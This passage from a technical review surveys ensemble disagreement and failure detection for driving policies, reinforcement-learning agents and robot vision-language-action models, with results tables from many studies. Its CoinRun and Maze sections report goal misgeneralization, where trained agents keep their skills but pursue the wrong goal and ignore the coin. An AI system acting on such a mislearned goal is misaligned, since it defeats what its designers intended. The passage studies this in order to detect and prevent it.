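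In the busy town, a policy that received the simulator's exact state, and so didn't need to interpret sensor data, succeeded on 65% of drives, about the same as RIP. It succeeded on 5% or fewer of drives in each of the other three settings.

### Disagreement before a crash

To test whether disagreement could warn of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and recorded that method's uncertainty four seconds before impact, an interval chosen with human drivers' reaction times in mind. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's density score was not. They show this in a plot but give no false-alarm rate in the text, so it is hard to tell how often a driver would have to respond unnecessarily.

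In a variant called AdaRIP, the demonstrator supplies a plan whenever the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold. The car follows the demonstrator's plan, and the ensemble trains on the new example. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose as the demonstrator supplied more plans. Filos and colleagues did not compare this with queries at random times, so the improvement may come more from the extra demonstrations than from their timing. They also warn that AdaRIP needs many examples and can forget what it learned earlier.

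A later comparison was much less favourable to RIP. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) ran 100 tasks in the training town and 100 in another, all in heavy traffic. They counted a task as failed if the car hit another car or stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

| Method | Stalled, training town | Collided, training town | Stalled, new town | Collided, new town |
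|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Single model | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |

In total, RIP failed on 77% of tasks in the training town and 83% in the new one. The single model failed less often, on 65% and 74%. Samsami and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, which predicts the car's speed from two learned features related to the surrounding traffic. But RIP's high failure rate in the training town still suggests a weakness that disagreement between ensemble members cannot fix. Cars in the demonstrations often wait in traffic, so a model can learn that a stationary car usually stays stationary. If every member learns this, they all favour the same wrong plan.

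### Disagreement about changed physics

Ensembles can also predict the environment's next state instead of a demonstrator's action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. They monitored agents that had learned simulated control tasks by reinforcement learning, not imitation. Partway through each episode, they changed the physics, for example by making the robot heavier, pushing on one of its limbs or altering its motor commands.

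Their detector draws 200 predictions from each network and measures each one's error against the state that actually follows. The anomaly score is the smallest of these errors, so one accurate prediction is enough for the detector to treat the step as normal. They compared this score with the variance of the predictions, which combines disagreement between networks with each network's own uncertainty. The table gives AUROC for large changes in physics.

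| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On two of the four tasks, variance did no better than guessing. Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often made similar, confident and wrong predictions after a change. Part of the reason is that a change may not show up in the networks' inputs. If a robot's arm becomes heavier while it is in a familiar position, the state and action look the same as in training and only the outcome differs, so nothing in the inputs makes the networks' predictions diverge.

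Prediction error is available only after an action has taken effect, so it can prompt the agent to stop but cannot prevent the first bad step. No method reliably detected changes of about 1%, though these hardly affected the agents' performance. Thresholds were also hard to set. The largest error on familiar data worked well as a threshold on three tasks but was far too high on HalfCheetah, whose longer episodes contained more chance peaks in error.

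### When the goal moves

A test environment can keep the same physics as training and change only where the goal is. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and gaps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the right-hand wall. On test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, the paper's term for when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

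The same thing happened in Maze, where a mouse had learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In another version, the goal in training was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

More varied training can fix the problem if the engineer knows what to vary. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Maze was harder, because the mouse relied on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that select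 levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible score. These methods gave the agent more practice on levels with the cheese away from the corner, and in some cases it learned to pursue the cheese, which it did not do when trained on randomly sampled levels.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

If engineers have not foreseen a change in the environment, they must rely on the agent to detect it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a CoinRun agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent could ask the mentor for one action. They tested several rules for when to ask, using 1,000 levels. Five rules used the agent's action probabilities or logits, such as the highest probability or the entropy. Two used Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network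 to map familiar inputs close to one point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. One of these took the game image as input, and the other took the agent's internal features.

The agent collected more coins with every rule than with no help. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat all five rules based on actions and roughly matched the better version of Deep SVDD. With the action-based rules, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely asked when it passed the coin.

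Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the mentor should act. Both did far better than any of the other rules. The controller that received the game image called the mentor on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and on none without one. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the mentor on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This fits an earlier finding by Langosco and colleagues that their agent's estimate of future reward was almost the same whether or not a coin was visible.

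Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a 2026 follow-up in which Czempin and colleagues tested an ensemble. Once the agent asked for help, the mentor now kept control until the end of the level. The baseline tossed a weighted coin at the start of each level to decide whether the mentor should play all of it. Neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat this baseline. The two best rules were to ask when the agent's highest action probability was low and to ask with a small fixed probability at every step.

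The second of these rules is the random baseline from the first study, but with a permanent handover it acts as a timer. If the agent asks with probability 0.002 per step, the chance that it has asked is 18% after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000. An agent that finishes quickly rarely asks, while one stuck at the wall almost always asks eventually, and the mentor can then go back for the coin. The permanent handover probably also explains why a low top probability did well in the follow-up but not in the first study. A single action from the mentor at the wall helps little, but a mentor who takes over there can still finish the level.

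Plaut points out that the timer works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request would come too late. In a related CoinRun test, OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, found that catastrophes were much easier to predict shortly before they happened than long in advance.

Random asking also did well in a broader comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including games, grid mazes and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten. Most of these tests changed a task's difficulty or appearance but kept its goal the same, so the weakness of OOD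 detectors in control is not limited to tests that move the coin. The study did not include ensembles.

### Why the change looks familiar

Placing the coin in the middle of a level changes only a few pixels. Every level already has a new layout and new obstacles, and both the coin and the ground beneath it appeared in training. A detector that measures how unusual the image is therefore has no basis for giving the coin's position more weight than a monster's. The coin matters because of what the designer wants, which can't be determined from the training levels because "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward on all of them.

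Disagreement could in principle reveal this ambiguity, because the two goals call for different actions once the agent has passed the coin, but only if some member of the ensemble pursues the coin. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour across several random seeds, which suggests that the members of an ordinary ensemble would all agree on running past the coin, as simplicity bias would predict. A dynamics model would not help either, because the character runs and jumps just as it did in training.

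These CoinRun and Maze studies all used reinforcement learning, and none tested an imitation learner. An imitation learner could face the same ambiguity if its demonstrator had only collected coins beside the right-hand wall, because the demonstrations would show only movement to the right. But its errors could differ, since it learns from actions rather than reward.

### Learning both readings of the goal

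Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to obtain the missing coverage in *CoinRun* by learning two reward functions. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learns which situations earned a reward in training. The agent then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and records the first 50 steps of each. ACE uses these unlabelled images to find two reward functions that both fit the training levels but differ on the new ones. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other getting the coin.

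The approach resembles DivDis, with reward functions in place of classifiers. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each of the two reward functions and picked the correct function, which takes one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version did not ask a person and instead maximised the average of the two functions.

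| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent was barely better than the fixed rule, so it collected most of its coins by accident. ACE's agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The average reward gave part of the benefit without human input, but choosing the right function worked better.

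Armstrong and colleagues did not use disagreement between the two functions to trigger a query during play. Disagreement would have been a useful signal because the functions differ at a coin in the middle of a level and at a wall with no coin. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard to reproduce, and even the best agent missed the coin on 28% of levels. The agent also had to explore the changed levels before anyone told it which goal was right. Such exploration is harmless in a video game, but a robot could do damage while collecting the same data.

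## Failure detection on robots with generative and vision-language-action policies

A robot can finish its task in an unfamiliar scene and fail in one that looks ordinary. Detecting an OOD state, predicting that a task will fail and preventing harm are therefore separate problems. Much recent work on robots tries to predict task failure, and it uses policies far larger than the small networks of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger.

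### Policies that generate actions from noise

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of actions by removing noise in small steps, guided by the current camera images. In flow matching, a related method, a network outputs a velocity at each point, and the policy follows these velocities from the random start to a finished sequence. Different starts can lead to different sequences, so one policy can represent several ways of doing a task.

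A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes a written instruction, such as "put the fruit in the bowl". Developers usually build one from a pretrained model of images and text by adding a part that generates actions, often by flow matching. π0.5, a VLA used in several of the studies below, has 3.6 billion parameters.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, considered that pretraining several policies of that size would take too much compute. They instead fine-tuned one pretrained policy several times with the data in a different order, a form of late branching. Running the ensemble also takes time. SmolVLA, a small VLA, needed 170 milliseconds to generate one action sequence. Comparison with one other member added 89 milliseconds, and comparison with three added 251.

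Smaller diffusion policies can still use the standard ensemble method. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) trains several policies independently on the same data, controls a suturing robot with the average of their action sequences, and uses the covariance of those sequences as the OOD signal. This method works if each situation has one right action.

### When two good actions look like disagreement

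Suppose a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left, at −0.8, or on the right, at +0.8, and the demonstrators chose each side half the time. Two diffusion policies learn this distribution perfectly. If each generates one action from its own random start, the two actions fall on opposite sides in half of all decisions on average, and their variance is then 0.64. Any variance threshold below 0.64 therefore gives a false alarm on half of all decisions, even though both policies handle the scene correctly. With five policies and a threshold below 0.4, the average false alarm rate rises to 15 in 16, because all five actions rarely fall on the same side.

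Sampling several actions from a single policy has the same defect. According to *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026), the spread of sampled actions summarises the overall diversity of possible actions.

One remedy is to give all the policies the same random start. Suppose the first policy goes left if the start is negative and right if it is positive, while the second switches sides at 0.1. They now choose different sides only if the start is between 0 and 0.1, which happens about 4% of the time if it is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average variance falls from 0.32 to about 0.03.

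Römer and colleagues avoid comparing finished actions at all. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), follows one policy's path from noise to action and measures how much another policy's velocity differs at each point along it. Under some regularity conditions, they prove that

KL divergence from p₁ to p₂ = ∫ s/(1 − s) × average of ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds, for s from 0 to 1

where p₁ and p₂ are the two policies' action distributions, u₁ and u₂ are their velocities, and s runs from pure noise to the finished action. The weight s/(1 − s) is 1 halfway along and 9 at s = 0.9, so late differences count most. Two policies that have learned the same left-or-right behaviour have the same velocities everywhere and score zero. The average over all pairs of members is approximately an upper bound on their mutual information.

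On ten long simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues found that VFD correlated more strongly with the failure rate than the distance between independently generated actions did. For SmolVLA, the rank correlation was 0.71 for VFD and 0.50 for action distance. For FastWAM, a policy with 6 billion parameters, it was 0.44 for VFD and −0.12 for action distance, so the policy failed slightly less often on tasks with more spread-out actions.

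### Unfamiliar scenes that end well

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) measured how much OOD detection differs from failure prediction. It tested OpenVLA, another VLA, on ten simulated tasks while changing the camera position, lighting, background, object layout, instruction, image noise or the robot's starting pose. The robot succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 trials with such changes. A perfect OOD detector that halted the robot in every changed trial would have stopped all 751 of these successes.

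Their own OOD detector had an AUROC of 0.945. It was trained on the same seven kinds of change in other tasks, so this result does not show that it would recognise a new kind. A separate failure predictor combined the kind of change with the robot's actions and the policy's internal features so far. Its AUROC was 0.850 after 60 of a maximum 220 actions.

Römer and colleagues found the same gap when they compared VFD with random network distillation and logpZO, two scores that measure only how unfamiliar an observation is. The second fits a flow-matching model to the training observations and scores new ones by how poorly they fit. The tests covered a simulated block-pushing task, altered versions of the simulated household tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, and 152 trials on a real arm with new objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background.

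Detectors were compared by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. VFD with two members averaged 0.72, and logpZO, the best of the other scores, averaged 0.64. VFD did not flag 81% of successes, compared with 58% for logpZO. These figures imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. VFD's disagreement score did better overall because it raised fewer false alarms in harmless new scenes, even though it missed more failures.

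### Disagreement from one policy

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, obtain disagreement without training a second policy. Their method, PFD, works as follows:

1. Draw two thin random matrices, A and B, and add (σ/√d)ABᵀ to one of the policy's weight matrices, where d is its number of inputs and σ sets the strength of the change. Do the same for the other selected layers.
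2. Make four altered copies in this way and keep them fixed for the whole trial.
3. Generate an action sequence from the original and each copy, all with the same random start.
4. Average the variance over the sequence, then over the five most recent decisions.

Only the original policy controls the robot. A and B have 64 columns each, so for a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, each copy needs about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million.

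PFD assumes that small changes to the weights will hardly affect an action that the training data determine. However, it does nothing to make the altered copies fit the training data, whereas each ensemble member is trained on that data and Quint's Perturb and Correct refits a layer after each random change. PFD's results therefore depend heavily on the perturbation strength σ. On a real arm, AUROC was 0.750 at σ = 0.1 and 0.400 at σ = 0.3, while the best σ in simulation was 0.6. Lee and Har chose σ using trials that included failures, so PFD still needs some failures for tuning, although it needs no training.

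The tests of PFD used π0.5 in 6,000 simulated trials where objects had been moved, their appearance altered or the surroundings changed. Another 50 trials used a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and now had to handle a black cup. Detection time is the fraction of a trial elapsed at the first alarm, averaged over the failures caught. The first three columns of the table are for simulation and the last three for the real arm.

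| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | AUROC, real | Balanced accuracy, real | Detection time, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.866 | 0.760 | 56% | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.712 | 49% | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48% |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.843 | 0.706 | 57% | 0.716 | 0.725 | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 68% | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60% |
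| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.568 | 72% | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51% |

PFD beat the variance of sampled actions in all 12 simulated settings, but only modestly, so the spread of one policy's actions is still informative about failure despite the left-or-right problem. Random network distillation did best on the real arm, though that test had only 20 failures. It may have done well there because an unusual image is a good sign of trouble when there is a single task and a fixed workspace.

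All the scores did badly in one simulated setting where objects had moved. PFD did best, at 0.640. In a similar setting, the policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be. PFD detected that failure, but if every altered copy relies on the same memorised position, their actions will agree and PFD could miss the failure.

### Comparison with trained ensembles

Lee and Har did not train an ensemble. The closest comparison comes from Römer and colleagues, who replaced the second member with a copy of the policy that had ordinary random noise, not low-rank noise, in its weights. These are the results on the real arm:

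| Comparison | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned policies | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies, cheapest settings | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a noisy copy, cheapest settings | 0.68 | 29 ms |

With the same settings, training the second policy added only two percentage points. Comparing the policies at more points and adding ensemble members helped more. All the fine-tuned policies shared one pretrained base, which may have limited their diversity.

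Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, found a larger gap with smaller policies trained separately. They used three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark and displaced the arm or the objects at the start. Two trained policies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.831, compared with 0.775 for the best of seven methods that used one policy. These seven methods place a Gaussian distribution over the policy's last-layer weights and measure how the generated actions would vary.

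Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also found an error in one such method, BayesDiff, which treats the weights as independent of the action they have generated so far. Suppose a policy takes T steps from noise to action, and an error in the weights shifts the action by 1/T at each step. If the errors were independent, their variances would add up to T × (1/T)² = 1/T. But one set of weights generates the whole action, so the shifts add up before being squared, and the variance is (T × 1/T)² = 1. With 50 steps, assuming independence gives only 2% of the correct variance. Using more steps to make the actions more accurate would therefore also make the policy appear more certain. On robomimic, BayesDiff's estimates were between 6% and 23% of the correct variance, depending on the task.

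The corrected method, CoMP, had a balanced accuracy of 0.794 with π0.5 on nine LIBERO tasks. These tests did not include an ensemble. In failed trials, CoMP's first alarm came on average 47% of the way through, or after about 190 of the 400 steps allowed. CoMP took 1.85 seconds per decision, and the fastest single-policy method took half a second. Avoiding a second policy saves training and storage but may not make the robot faster.

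The last layer may also lack information needed for the score. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues made instructions progressively vaguer, the uncertainty computed from ordinary last-layer features stayed nearly constant. When they added the policy's internal summaries of the image and the instruction, uncertainty rose with vagueness for all but one method.

Disagreement can also be used before deployment to choose which demonstrations to request. Römer and colleagues compared ways of choosing 150 new demonstrations for three real tasks. The robot succeeded in 47% of trials with demonstrations selected using VFD and in 39% with randomly selected ones, the next best method. Random selection was also a strong baseline in the CoinRun studies, but here disagreement beat it.

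### Detectors built on a policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA's last-layer features, using trials that people labelled as successes or failures. On simulated tasks held out from training, its best version had an average AUROC of 0.780. The distance to the nearest familiar features scored 0.739, the variance of ten sampled actions 0.708, Mahalanobis distance 0.675 and random network distillation 0.660. The comparison did not include a trained ensemble.

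SAFE's average lead came mostly from OpenVLA and from the SimplerEnv simulator, where SAFE scored 0.848 and the best alternative 0.747. With the VLA π0 on LIBERO, the variance of sampled actions scored slightly higher than SAFE, at 0.752 against 0.733. SAFE also needs examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect on a real robot.

Other detectors learn only from successful behaviour. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared many candidate scores on policies trained for a single task. According to *SAFE*, logpZO and random network distillation did best in that comparison, but overfitted to the training tasks when one detector was used for several tasks.

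FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines random network distillation on the policy's view of the scene with the entropy of its sampled actions. It computes this entropy by dividing the possible hand positions into cells and measuring how widely the samples spread across them. Entropy alone would flag the familiar left-or-right scene, but random network distillation should not. Lee and Har, and Römer and colleagues, ran the two scores separately, so their results provide little evidence about the combination.

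*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also combines two scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features from those in the training data. It is always computed from the same random start, so it depends only on the observation.

The second score compares overlapping plans. If a policy predicts ten actions and executes five, the last five of one plan cover the same period as the first five of the next. The score divides the mismatch by the distance the hand moves in that period, so an error of 1 cm counts as 0.5 during a precise 2 cm motion and as 0.05 during a 20 cm one. Lazzati and colleagues interpret such policies as implicit ensembles, and this score measures the disagreement between two predictions from the same policy without generating extra predictions. Because a successful policy may also change its plan, Seligmann and colleagues smooth the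 score heavily over time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

The tests covered six real tasks, with about 80 trials for each policy. The table shows results for π0.5 on three of these tasks, measured by area under the precision-recall curve. This measure reflects both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the detector catches, and higher values are better.

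| Score | Blocks | Drawer | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion loss on the policy's own actions | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Comparison of successive sets of sampled plans | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Overlap between successive single plans | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The main advantage of VLA-FAIL is speed. It was best on only one of these three tasks, but the first three methods in the table each used 32 samples per decision and could not run in real time. Entropy may have scored low on Cups because the demonstrations included several valid ways to do the task. But with X-VLA, a smaller policy, entropy scored 0.89 on the same task, so having several valid actions does not always make entropy unreliable.

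### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal calibration. An engineer runs the robot until it has succeeded 20 times, records the highest score in each successful trial, and sets the threshold at the largest of the 20. If a new successful trial comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the other 20 to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%, whatever the score measures. Lee and Har used this threshold on their real arm.

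The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score that never changes would satisfy it while missing every failure. The 4.8% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 20 trials can produce a higher rate. The 4.8% also applies to each trial, so false alarms still add up over many trials.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new trial and the calibration trials is equally likely. A shift breaks this. If new lighting adds 0.3 to every score, any successful trial that would have peaked less than 0.3 below the threshold now triggers a false alarm. If the shift lowers scores, the detector misses more failures. Römer and colleagues set thresholds that should have given false alarms on roughly 10% of successful trials. Across their tests, most of which involved a shift, the false alarm rate was 19% for VFD, 42% for logpZO and 46% for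 random network distillation.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a SAFE detector for such shifts. They rerun the policy with distracting objects in the scene or reworded instructions, then add these trials to the detector's training and calibration data. They tested the detector on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. The F1 score, which balances correct alarms against missed failures, rose from 0.409 to 0.541 with π0 and from 0.748 to 0.805 with π0-FAST, a related policy.

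Flagging every trial as a failure would have scored 0.732, so the result with π0 is less impressive than it looks. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also rose, from 0.263 to 0.381 with π0 and from 0.550 to 0.666 with π0-FAST. These figures are not comparable with AUROC elsewhere, because Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate the area from only nine calibrated thresholds, and a detector that always raises an alarm gets 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not claim that the altered trials are exchangeable with the original ones. Adding the altered trials can bring the threshold closer to what an expected shift requires, but it does not restore the formal guarantee.

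### Blocking actions with unpredictable outcomes

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough and the robot has a safe action to take next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, Conference on Robot Learning, 2025) presents a filter designed to meet both requirements by checking each action before the robot takes it. The filter relies on a world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state.

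A world model can make confident but wrong predictions about events missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid two areas, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked ordinary, so a detector that checked only that state would not flag it.

Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble to predict the next latent state from the current state and the action. They measure disagreement with a variant of mutual information that is quick to calculate for bell curves. Disagreement then enters the safety margin:

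margin = the lower of (distance from known hazards) and κ(ε − disagreement)

where ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ sets the scale. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a situation with a hazard margin of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.9 gets a margin of −0.4, so the filter treats it as a failure even though no known hazard is near.

The filter also looks ahead. It learns a value V for each state from the rule

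V(state) = (1 − γ) × margin + γ × the lower of (margin) and (highest V that any action can reach next)

where γ is slightly below 1. V is approximately the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the proposed action leads to a state with V above a small positive limit, the robot takes it. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest V. It can thus block an action whose immediate result is predictable but which leaves no way to avoid an unpredictable one later. ThriftyDAgger, by comparison, hands control to a person.

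Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real arm. In one, a person remotely controlled the arm to play Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower without toppling it. They report that the filter reliably steered the robot away from both known failures and ones missing from the training data.

The threshold ε is set by conformal calibration on familiar transitions, which guarantees that the filter counts at least a chosen share of such transitions as familiar. The calibration does not guarantee that the filter will block any particular share of dangerous transitions, because the calibration data contain no OOD examples. The filter can also miss an error that all the ensemble members share. It may block unfamiliar actions that would have worked, like a detector that halts the robot in every changed scene.
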